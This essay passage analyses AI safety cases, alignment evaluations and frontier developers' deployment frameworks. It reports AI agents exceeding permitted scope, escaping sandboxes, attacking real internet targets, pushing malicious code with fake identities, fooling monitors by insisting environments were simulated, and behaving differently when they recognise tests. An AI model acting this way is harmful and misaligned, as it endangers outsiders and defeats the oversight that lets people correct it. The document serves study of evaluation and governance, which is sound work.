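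A developer can claim that its system poses no cyber risk, but few people will believe it. The developer can make a weaker claim with more confidence, such as that the probability of damage above a stated amount is no more than 1%. The weaker claim is also more useful to a decision-maker because it includes the size of the risk, which she needs to judge whether the risk is acceptable.

Barrett and colleagues expanded one small part of a safety case with invented details to see how much confidence the case could support. They chose the claim that the company could detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. The argument allows one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to switch off the model. It also depends on a side-claim that no time passes between these steps. One defeater is that staff might not follow the emergency procedure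 under pressure.

The seven-day claim depends on seven components, all of which must hold. If they are independent, confidence in the claim is the product of the confidence in each. A more cautious method starts from 100% and subtracts the doubt about every component. With illustrative values such as 60%, 80% and 90%, the first method gave about 20% and the second gave zero. To reach 95% overall, each component needs about 99.3%:

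0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

A full safety case has many more components. If there were 50, each with 99.3% confidence, overall confidence would fall to about 70%. Reaching 95% overall would require 99.9% confidence in each component. Barrett and colleagues doubt that developers could honestly claim that much confidence about matters such as how future attackers will behave.

The calculation is probably too pessimistic, though. If a writer divides one vague step into three explicit ones, each with a little doubt, the total falls, even though reviewers now have more reason to believe the argument. The calculation also doesn't account for two different lines of evidence that support the same claim. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend using the totals only for comparisons, such as finding which doubt would be most useful to remove.

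Many engineers distrust numerical estimates of confidence in a safety case. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one a positive view. They also cite *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, in which Graydon and Holloway (2016) concluded that these methods need more validation before anyone relies on them to justify using a critical system. The methods' proponents had mostly illustrated them with examples instead of testing them, and some of the methods gave implausible results. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play a panel of experts who estimate the probabilities. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce, but models with similar training could all make the same mistake.

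The most serious difficulty is residual doubts. Developers can't test a model for types of attack that nobody has thought of, so they may promise to watch for new attacks after release, but the monitoring may not detect something unfamiliar. Assurance 2.0 then requires an assessment of the remaining risk, which means estimating the probability and severity of unknown attacks. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that society could withstand an attack that the developer failed to foresee. That may be sensible, but it requires evidence about hospitals, banks and power companies, which an AI developer is badly placed to provide.

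Barrett and colleagues also point out that standards for cars and aircraft specify how much work a developer must do to show that a system is safe, depending on the level of risk, and that frontier AI has no such standard. An AI company therefore decides for itself how much confidence is enough, usually while hoping to release the model.

### What happens before deployment

Feakins and colleagues, who work in the older tradition of safety engineering, think that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. They argue that aviation engineers consider an engine safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and that tests such as firing birds into it are only one part of the argument. Cases for frontier AI, by contrast, tend to begin with a finished model and infer that it is safe because tests found nothing wrong.

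This criticism is partly unfair to Buhl and colleagues, who recommend sketching the argument during development, using it to choose safeguards, and updating it after release. It applies better to Clymer and colleagues, who deliberately focus on deployment decisions. The comparison with engines is also limited, because engineers can usually explain how a change to a turbine blade affects its chance of breaking, while AI developers understand much less about how a change to the training data affects what a model will do. Records of careful development are worth including, but they are weaker evidence about a model's behaviour than about an engine's.

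A second criticism concerns hazard analysis, which safety engineers carry out first. Clymer and colleagues consider only catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a model that has learned a slightly wrong goal is then a hazard only once it could kill thousands. They also mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, which might cause psychological harm without causing a catastrophe. A safety case that omits such harms may be right about everything it covers, but a reader who sees only the word "safe" won't know they were left out.

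Their third criticism is about who accepts the remaining risk. In established practice, a risk owner decides whether to accept it or spend more on reducing it, and the developer records how people handled the risk. AI companies accept risks too, but Feakins and colleagues find that this is only implicit in documents such as system cards, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. In one of their examples, a developer trains a model on human feedback so that it refuses to help with weapons, and this makes it more sycophantic. The risk owner might accept the extra sycophancy in exchange for the safeguard. If nobody records that decision, later readers can't tell whether anyone weighed the two harms or overlooked one.

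Feakins and colleagues outline a safety case whose top claim is that the system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". They divide the claim between two dangers, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and argue for controls on each during development, at deployment and afterwards. Their outline covers more of a model's life than earlier ones did. But the top claim, as worded, includes no probability, so it is open to Barrett and colleagues' objection to yes-or-no claims.

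### Confirmation and paper compliance

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson has warned that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. A team that has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and may write the case after the important decisions have been made, using only the favourable results. The best-known example comes from Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review of the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, in which 14 people died. The aircraft's safety case had missed the main dangers. Feakins and colleagues cite the review when they describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what everybody already wanted to believe.

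Ryan Greenblatt similarly objects that safety cases for AI have bad effects on how people reason. He thinks companies should concentrate on collecting evidence and publishing risk reports. Feakins and colleagues reply that building a proper safety case involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, so his objection applies only to cases written badly or too late. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), which Habli also co-wrote, similarly describes the method as a shared way of thinking about safety that goes beyond producing a document.

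These replies describe good practice, but Leveson and Greenblatt are worried about what people do when they have a deadline. A method that works only for people who already want to find problems won't protect anyone from a company that doesn't want to find them. Under Greenblatt's alternative, a company could also select favourable evidence for a report as easily as for a safety case. A company writing a safety case at least has to state how the evidence supports its conclusion, which gives critics a specific argument to challenge.

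A better reply is to make somebody else responsible for criticising the safety case. Waymo has independent writers and reviewers, though all of them work for the company. Barrett and colleagues recommend three rounds of criticism, first from the team, then from coworkers who didn't work on the case, and finally from outsiders. They suggest that the team imagine the case has failed and ask why it most likely did. They also cite an external review of a missile defence system, which found that the system could launch by accident. Somebody involved in the review said this was discovered partly because the reviewers weren't strongly biased towards confirming that the system was safe.

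Clymer and colleagues suggested adding a "risk case" that argues for the opposite conclusion to the safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that Britain's Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them, and that the inventors of risk cases meant them to replace safety cases, not accompany them. That history is a reason for caution, but a developer might still learn something from paying a second team to argue against release.

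Buhl and colleagues report that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective, but that there is little empirical evidence that they work and the nature of risk makes such evidence hard to produce. Practitioners' approval is weak evidence, because people who were wrongly reassured by a safety case would also report that it works. A more direct test would be to insert known flaws into some safety cases and count how many the reviewers find.

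## What alignment evaluations show

Once developers can no longer argue that a model is too weak to cause serious harm, a safety case depends more on what the model tends to do, and most of the evidence about that comes from alignment evaluations. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, explains in *Investigating models for misalignment* that these evaluations have to determine whether a model will actually misbehave. Good behaviour is harder to prove than an ability, because a single success shows that a model can solve a problem, but no number of good runs shows that it will never misbehave.

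### From a cheating rate to a decision

Suppose a testing company runs three AI agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks over many steps) through 25 scenarios and counts how often each cheats. Model A cheats in 0.8% of runs, model B in 4.1% and model C in 62.8%.

The first hospital wants an agent to audit its scan reader by regularly comparing a sample of cleared scans with what later happened to the patients. An agent could cheat by inventing the results. To get from the testers' figure to a decision about model A, the board has to go through five steps:

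| Step | Conclusion | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Test result | The model cheated in 0.8% of test runs | How the testers define and detect cheating |
| Behaviour in use | It will cheat in about 0.8% of the hospital's audits | Whether the audits resemble the tests |
| Disposition | It tends to admit failure instead of faking success | Why it behaved well in the tests |
| Expected harm | Its cheating will cause a certain number of deaths a year | How many audits it does and what a faked one leads to |
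| Decision | The hospital may use it | Which risks are acceptable, and what the alternatives are |

Every step except the decision is epistemic, because evidence could show that its conclusion is false. Only the decision depends on the standard of acceptability. Values also affect the test result in the way Douglas described, because someone had to decide which shortcuts count as cheating, but once that definition is fixed, the rate of cheating is a matter of fact.

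The ranking is good evidence that model C cheats far more than the other two in situations like those in the test, but much weaker evidence about any particular job. If every scenario had the same number of runs, a model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, almost exactly model B's result. Model B's cheating may well be spread more evenly, but if it were all in one scenario, a hospital whose audits resembled that scenario would get only faked audits.

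Twenty-five scenarios are also a small sample of the work people give to agents. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, a model that never cheated in 25 randomly chosen scenarios might still cheat in about 11% of such scenarios. But testers rarely choose scenarios at random. They tend to look for situations that make cheating more likely, so the rate in routine work could be much lower than in the tests.

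Rankings can even reverse between settings. The AI company Anthropic tested its Claude models in two kinds of simulated scenario. In one, the model had to find data hidden in a computer network and could succeed only by going outside the permitted scope. In the other, it had a software task it could not complete without probing the limits of its sandbox, a closed test environment.

| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action, hidden-data task | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox, software task |
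|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (older) | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 (newer) | 33% | 0% |

Opus 4.6 looks better behaved than Mythos 5.1 on the hidden-data results alone, but worse on the software results alone. Different testers can disagree in the same way about one model. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned attacks more often than the older GPT-5.6 Sol, while OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. Both findings can be true, because AISI looked at one kind of misconduct and OpenAI averaged over many.

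Measured cheating rates also depend on how well the testers detect cheating. In its cheating tests, AISI has a language model read the record of each run and flag any action that breaks the rules or goes outside the task's scope. Since this monitor may miss some cases, AISI treats its figures as lower bounds. NIST, the American standards agency, similarly warns that its counts of detected cheating are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model". Missed cheating would reverse the order of models A and B only if the testers detected B's cheating more than five times as reliably as A's. That seems unlikely, though OpenAI found that models of the GPT-6 Astra class could evade its monitoring of their written reasoning when it told them to.

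### Why no rate is acceptable in itself

Suppose an agent does 1,000 jobs a year for the hospital and cheats as often as it did in the tests. Those jobs might be choosing old scans for a teaching folder, where a faked result wastes a minute of a lecturer's time, or auditing the scan reader, where 1 in 100 faked audits hides a fault that kills a patient.

| Job | Cheating in 0.8% of runs | Cheating in 62.8% of runs |
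|---|---|---|
| Choosing scans for teaching | 8 minutes lost a year | About 10 hours lost a year |
| Auditing the scan reader | 0.08 deaths a year | 6.3 deaths a year |

The hospital could reasonably use the worst model for the teaching folder if it were cheap enough. It might reject the best one for the audits, because 0.08 deaths a year is one death every 12 or 13 years, and at £2 million per death prevented, avoiding them would be worth up to £160,000 a year. But if the hospital would otherwise do no audits, the same model might save lives. Whether 0.8% is acceptable therefore depends on the job and the alternative, and calling it "low" or "safe" without naming them doesn't answer that question.

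A model can be better aligned than its predecessor and still be expected to do more harm. In April 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos Preview appeared to be its best-aligned model so far, but that it was also more capable than earlier models and used more autonomously. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* quotes the company as saying that the model "likely poses the greatest alignment-related risk" of any it had released. If a new model misbehaves half as often per task as the old one but people give it ten times as many tasks, it will misbehave five times as often in total. Each failure may also do more damage. According to The Decoder, AISI warns that the consequences of cheating could grow with capability even if the rate stays constant.

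Anthropic explained the paradox by comparing the model to an expert mountain guide, whose skill takes climbers to more dangerous places. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects that climbers choose to climb, whereas most people affected by AI are more like passengers on a plane. The analogy explains why expected harm can rise, but the objection is about whether that harm is acceptable, and alignment scores provide no evidence about that.

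### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Using test results to predict how a model will behave in actual use assumes that it behaves the same way in both settings, but a model that can tell them apart might not. The hospital's scan reader can't notice that a scan comes from the vendor's archive, but a language model may well notice that the "colleague" messaging it writes like another language model.

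Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and never cheats in those, but cheats in 5% of the runs it classifies as real. It will cheat in 1% of test runs and, if it never classifies real work as a test, in 5% of real runs. Running more tests would not correct this underestimate, just as it would not correct the error in the vendor's test on new scanners only.

A model that believes it is in a simulation may also do things it would not do to real people. In Anthropic's hidden-data scenario, every run in which a model took a severely harmful action also contained reasoning that the situation was fake in some way. In 76% of Mythos 5's harmful runs, the model treated the whole environment as a simulation. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers were real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. A model that suspects a test can therefore look better than it is if it expects to be judged,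 or worse if it believes nobody can get hurt.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) measured evaluation awareness by asking models to sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts into tests and real use. Each model's score was the probability that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing would score 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

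A model that can recognise a test when asked may not otherwise consider whether it is being tested. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) therefore examined whether models can distinguish tests from real use and whether they tend to do so unprompted. In their scenarios, each model acted as a research assistant inside an AI company and had chances to sabotage safety research.

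A model may also suspect that it is being tested without writing this down. Failure First, an analysis of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, puts the rate of this unspoken awareness at about 29%. To detect it, researchers must interpret the model's internal activity, which is less certain than reading its words. OpenAI tracks a related behavior, verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or rewarded.

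These figures measure different things, so they can't be combined into a trend. They show that testers can no longer assume a model is unaware of the test. If a tester finds no suspicion in the model's written reasoning, that is some evidence, though not very strong, that the model was unaware.

### When finding nothing is evidence

Absence of evidence is evidence of absence when a test could have found something. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that a model has some dangerous tendency, and *d* the probability that the test would reveal the tendency if the model had it. Suppose the test gives no false positives.

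1. The probability that the model has the tendency and passes anyway is *p*(1 − *d*).
2. The probability that it lacks the tendency, and so passes, is 1 − *p*.
3. If the model passes, the probability that it has the tendency is therefore *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

If the probability beforehand was 20%, a pass changes it as follows:

| Chance that the test would reveal the tendency | Probability of the tendency after a pass |
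|---|---|
| 90% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 18% |
| 0% | 20% |

How much a clean result shows depends on *d*, so a developer who reports finding no problem also needs to show that its tests would have found one. One way is to run the same test on a model known to have the problem. Anthropic did this with a simplified simulation of an incident in which OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. None of Anthropic's production models carried out the attack, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained in settings that encourage cheating did so in 38% of runs.

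This makes the zeros much more informative. If a production model had been as prone to the attack as the altered version, it would have had less than a 1% chance of completing even ten runs without attacking. But a model that attacked in 1 run in 100 would have a 90% chance of doing so. The altered version also did not hide its behaviour, so the comparison provides little evidence about a model that misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is watching.

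Claude Mythos 5 illustrates the bottom row of the table. Before its release, Anthropic judged its behaviour roughly comparable to that of Claude Opus 4.8, slightly behind Mythos Preview and ahead of every other earlier Claude model. Anthropic also noted some reckless actions in pursuit of users' goals, but its tests gave no warning of misconduct as severe as what followed. It later explained that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise that showed mixed signs of being simulated and real and had no solution within the permitted scope. For that failure, *d* was close to zero, so the good results were no evidence that it was absent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly cautions that an absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

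Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts, the records of what its models did, found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic had overlooked a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Finding all four known incidents supports, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 47%. This is useful but limited evidence, and the rate for unknown incidents could be lower, because the people who designed the search knew what the four looked like.

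The model's own reasoning can also lower *d*. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it took the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. When Anthropic removed those statements, the monitor flagged about half.

### The cyber-testing incidents of 2026

In July 2026 AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block misuse, to measure their capabilities. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 with Mythos 5, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) also reports. The other was one of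 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm but acknowledged that harm had sometimes been only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on human vigilance.

Nine of 43 runs is 21%, with a 95% interval from about 10% to 36%. Even that interval is too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left instructions and accounts that later agents found and used. The other five models had no incidents in the remaining 44 runs. But if they had about nine runs each, a model that misbehaves in a quarter of runs could have had no incidents by chance, so this exercise does not show that those models are safer.

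The 21% figure also comes from unusual conditions. In some runs, a setup mistake made it look as if the agent could succeed only by going beyond the task, and AISI had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. These conditions don't fully explain the behavior, since in some runs the agent went beyond the task even though it had what it needed to solve it as intended.

Anthropic's four incidents happened in exercises from an outside partner. According to the prompts, there was no internet access, but an error had made it available. In the incident that worries Anthropic most, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, and then got into a security company's database.

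Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), an early account of three of these incidents, treated them as closer to operational failures. It attributed the models' attacks on real targets to a belief that the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic later withdrew that interpretation and admitted that it had inferred too much about what a model believed from what the model wrote. It now thinks the models were reckless in pursuing the task and biased in their reasoning, interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing.

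The change is based partly on experiments. Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the computer outputs from the incident one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the outputs likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised signs of a real system in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic also restarted the model from just before it committed to its plan and edited the evidence in front of it. Signs that the system was real raised the share of runs in which the model acknowledged that it might be from about 11% to 88%, but the model still went ahead in roughly 45% of runs with or without those signs. When a line stated outright that the system was on the public internet, the model always abandoned its original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

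The model stopped when it was certain that the system was real, so it was not wholly indifferent. But its behaviour barely changed when it admitted that the system might be real, so it was not simply mistaken either. A model like this is dangerous when the facts are unclear, as they often are in real work.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, reached a similar view of the AISI incident by recreating it in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated, and it frequently attacked even in situations where it answered, if asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar problems, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even when the model reasons that it is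 in a simulation. This is sensible after July, when models applied that reasoning to the real internet. But Anthropic fairly objects that in a simulated test, a model that calls the environment fake is right, and its harmful actions are less worrying if the simulation is obvious.

The same uncertainty applies to the improvement seen in newer models. In Anthropic's hidden-data scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they recognise the evaluation. Anthropic found that the newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and were less likely to cause severe harm when they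 reached that conclusion. This supports the training explanation, unless the models had suspicions that they didn't write down. Anthropic's absolute rates are probably too high, since another AI system was trying to provoke misconduct.

### What the incidents change

An incident can change the estimate of how often a model misbehaves, people's confidence in such estimates, or the standard for acceptable risk. These changes call for different responses, and an incident can justify some of these changes without justifying the others.

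The estimate rose sharply for Mythos 5 in hard cybersecurity exercises, but it should rise less for ordinary use. Anthropic thinks this behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack, and it found that the filters on its released models would have blocked the three incidents it studied most closely. However, Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs on ordinary software tasks, so the recklessness is not limited to cybersecurity.

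Confidence in other models should also fall, because they passed tests similar to the ones Anthropic used, which failed to reveal a serious problem. Suppose people thought a developer's tests had a 90% chance of revealing a dangerous tendency, and now think the chance is 50%. With the same 20% starting probability as before, a model that passed last year goes from a 2.4% chance of having the tendency to an 11% chance, although nobody has seen it do anything wrong. A board that required a chance below 5% would have to withdraw its approval, even though its standard hadn't changed.

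AISI had allowed open internet access because this "was judged to be acceptable" with earlier models, and it admitted that it had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as capabilities advanced. This failure to update an estimate would have been a mistake under any standard. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how AISI responded by pausing its riskiest cyber tests, tightening its controls on internet access, introducing live monitoring and changing how it makes decisions about risk. Testers now have to justify internet access instead of granting it by default, which raises the standard of evidence for taking the risk.

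AISI (2026) also says that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This resembles the credible limits that Van Lier and colleagues require. It also makes safety depend less on alignment evaluations, whose results are hard to apply to new settings.

None of this settles how much risk testers may impose on outsiders to learn what a model can do. The software project's maintainer had not agreed to take part in a government safety test, and would have had the same complaint if the risk had been as small as AISI once believed. Society gains from the tests, and that may justify running them. But testers needed that justification as much before July as after it, and they would still need it if the next model misbehaved less often.

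## How AI companies decide to deploy

When an AI company releases a model, it exposes far more people to risk than a government test does, and it usually decides for itself whether that risk is acceptable. In safety engineering terms, the company is the risk owner. It also builds the model, runs most of the tests and earns the revenue. The largest companies have published frameworks describing how they decide.

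### The standards and who applies them

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic used to commit publicly not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", though it never gave those levels a number. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy matched levels of capability with the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pause if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time.

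Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026. Under the version that took effect that July, the company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It must analyse the risk that remains from each main threat after its safeguards, assess the overall risk, and explain whether it believes the risks are "justified by corresponding benefits", a judgement that has replaced the earlier limit.

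The policy also contains a stricter standard, which Anthropic recommends to the whole industry but won't commit to following alone. For example, if a model could sabotage an organisation's work, its developer should make "a strong argument" that the model won't do so in a way that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a good argument, and thinks that outside bodies should eventually decide.

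Until then, Anthropic makes its decisions in four steps:

1. Its own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Colleagues, and usually some trusted outsiders, look for weaknesses in the draft.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the member of staff in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what the company may develop or deploy.
4. They inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors.

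In the third step, the same two people judge whether the evidence is good enough and whether the risk is worth taking. Waymo separates these jobs more clearly, because the people who write its safety case don't sit on the board that approves a release. Anthropic's board and trust normally hear about a decision after the executives have made it. They have to approve it only if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already create.

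At least 200 Anthropic employees see the full report, and staff can report breaches of the company's policy anonymously. The trust can request an external review. Otherwise, one is required only if Anthropic concludes that a model has crossed its threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information readers need to judge the risk. External reviewers can publish their objections but can't stop a release. The policy gives no role to the people who would be harmed.

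OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Models with "High" capability need these safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but OpenAI's leadership accepts any remaining risk and makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

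The word "sufficiently" is as vague as "acceptable." In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, ailabwatch called the framework "underspecified" because its sections on safeguards contain almost nothing about how sure OpenAI needs to be that the safeguards work. Two reviewers could agree that the safeguards have a 90% chance of working but disagree about whether that is sufficient.

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), to explain how its practices fit new laws, including California's and the EU's. It has separate parts on deciding whether to accept a risk and on who is responsible for managing it, but the older framework remains the foundation.

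In August 2026, OpenAI applied the older framework to Astra, a model it was preparing for release. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that the model had critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's evidence didn't show that Astra had reached the critical level, but the company could no longer be confident that it hadn't.

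Google DeepMind revised its Frontier Safety Framework twice in 2025. Once a model reaches one of the framework's critical capability levels, the company prepares a safety case to show that it has reduced the severe risks to an acceptable level. A corporate governance body must approve the case before general release. The September revision extended these reviews to large internal deployments of models that could greatly accelerate AI research.

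| Company | What the remaining risk must be | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Justified by corresponding benefits" | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | "Sufficiently" minimised | Its leadership, unless the board reverses the decision |
| Google DeepMind | At an acceptable level | An internal governance body |

None of these standards includes a probability, so a company could apply any of them in good faith whether the yearly chance of catastrophe was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10 million.

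### When the standard depends on competitors

Anthropic gave up its unconditional promise because the total risk from AI depends on every developer. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while careless ones continued, the careless ones would set the pace of development, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. It says this hasn't happened yet but looks likely.

An invented example shows how much this argument depends on how other companies would respond. Suppose four companies each create a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe a year, for a total of about 4 in 1,000. If one of them stops, the total falls to about 3 in 1,000. Stopping makes the world less safe only if the other three companies' combined risk then rises by more than a third, perhaps because they lose the first company's research or its good example. That could happen, but testing the first company's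 models can't show that it would.

Anthropic's firmest commitments apply when competition is least of a concern. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a model that can automate AI research, it will delay its own such model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that has or will soon have such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions. Neither commitment covers the situation Anthropic expects, in which careless competitors are close behind. It says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but it hasn't promised to.

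The other companies have similar clauses. AiNews' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reports that OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed and announce the adjustment publicly. Google DeepMind wrote in February 2025 that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

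These clauses may be sensible, but they replace the question of whether the risk is acceptable with whether releasing the model is better than the alternative. A company that releases a model because its rivals are worse is arguing the second point, which could be true even if nobody should have to bear the risk. Anthropic partly recognises this, because its policy requires it to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the total.

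### The misalignment argument in Anthropic's Risk Report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is the most detailed example of such a framework in practice. The 186-page report describes the company's models as of 15 July and covers three threats: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons.

The misalignment chapter covers Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that is slightly more capable overall. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic doesn't intend to release Model 2. That decision removes little of the risk in this chapter, because the main worry is that a model might sabotage work inside Anthropic. For example, it could falsify safety research and make a later catastrophe more likely. Using a model internally is therefore also a deployment decision.

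In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes Anthropic's formal review before internal use. But this review is much shorter than the one before a public release and consists mostly of discussions among key people. Anthropic first used Model 2 on a small scale in places with better controls.

Anthropic calls a model's computation misaligned if it could influence the output and a reasonable person who fully understood it would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the company's written principles for the model. Honest mistakes don't count. The company then divides misalignment into three kinds:

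- **Known.** Anthropic has reason to think that it exists.
- **Unknown and pervasive.** Anthropic has no such reason, and the misalignment would affect the model's behaviour across a wide range of situations.
- **Unknown and context-dependent.** Anthropic has no such reason, and the misalignment would appear only in conditions narrow enough for tests to miss.

For each kind, the expected harm is

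likelihood × harm if it occurs × share of the harm that nobody prevents,

and the risk from misalignment that arises by accident is the sum of the three results. Anthropic puts words in place of numbers:

| Kind of misalignment | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs | Share not prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | High | Low | Low |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very low | Not rated | Somewhat low |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Low, when combined with harm | Rated with likelihood | Low |

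Anthropic rates known misalignment as likely because it has seen models misbehave. It considers the harm low because the models seemed to be trying too hard to complete their tasks rather than pursuing aims of their own. Pervasive misalignment would probably have shown up in training or tests, and earlier models with similar training didn't have it. Anthropic has the same type of evidence against context-dependent misalignment, but that evidence is weaker because a narrow problem is easier to miss, so Anthropic is less confident in ruling it out.

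This breakdown helps critics see which estimate they disagree with, but the ratings are words, so readers can't multiply them to get a probability. If "high" means certain, the entry for known misalignment comes to 1 in 100 when "low" means 1 in 10, and 1 in a million when "low" means 1 in 1,000. Mowshowitz doubts that the ratings have strict definitions and calls the conclusion "kind of vibey".

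The estimates also depend on each other. Anthropic's most important claim is that its models are unlikely to be able to undermine its oversight without leaving evidence. It acknowledges that many of its other claims would fail if this one were false. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a model has pervasive misalignment, and that Anthropic would normally prevent nine-tenths of the resulting harm. If these were independent, the chance of unprevented harm would be 1 in 10,000. But if the misalignment is still unknown, the company's tests have already missed it, and staff may fail to stop the harm for the same reason. They might then prevent almost none of it, and the chance would be close to 1 in 1,000. Mowshowitz makes this objection without the numbers. Anthropic claims only that the harm is "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

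Finally, Anthropic lists eight ways in which misalignment could lead to catastrophe and argues that considering these is enough. They include sabotaging safety research, corrupting the training data of future models and influencing decisions in major governments. Mowshowitz finds the list useful but doesn't think addressing eight foreseen dangers gives much assurance against an unforeseen one. The hospital's vendor would have the same problem if it retrained its model on 15 missed scans and then tested it on those same scans.

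### From "very low" to "low"

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment "very low". When it introduced Mythos Preview in April, it kept that rating but said the risk was higher than for earlier models. In August it raised the rating to "low", although it wrote that its arguments "likely still support" a rating of "very low". The Next Web also reported the change in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

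Anthropic raised the rating because the cyber-testing incidents had made it less certain. The incidents didn't follow any of the eight routes to catastrophe, but they showed that models that had passed its tests could still behave badly in the real world. Anthropic also issued the rating before it had studied some highly relevant evidence, the records of Mythos 5's behaviour in the British government's test.

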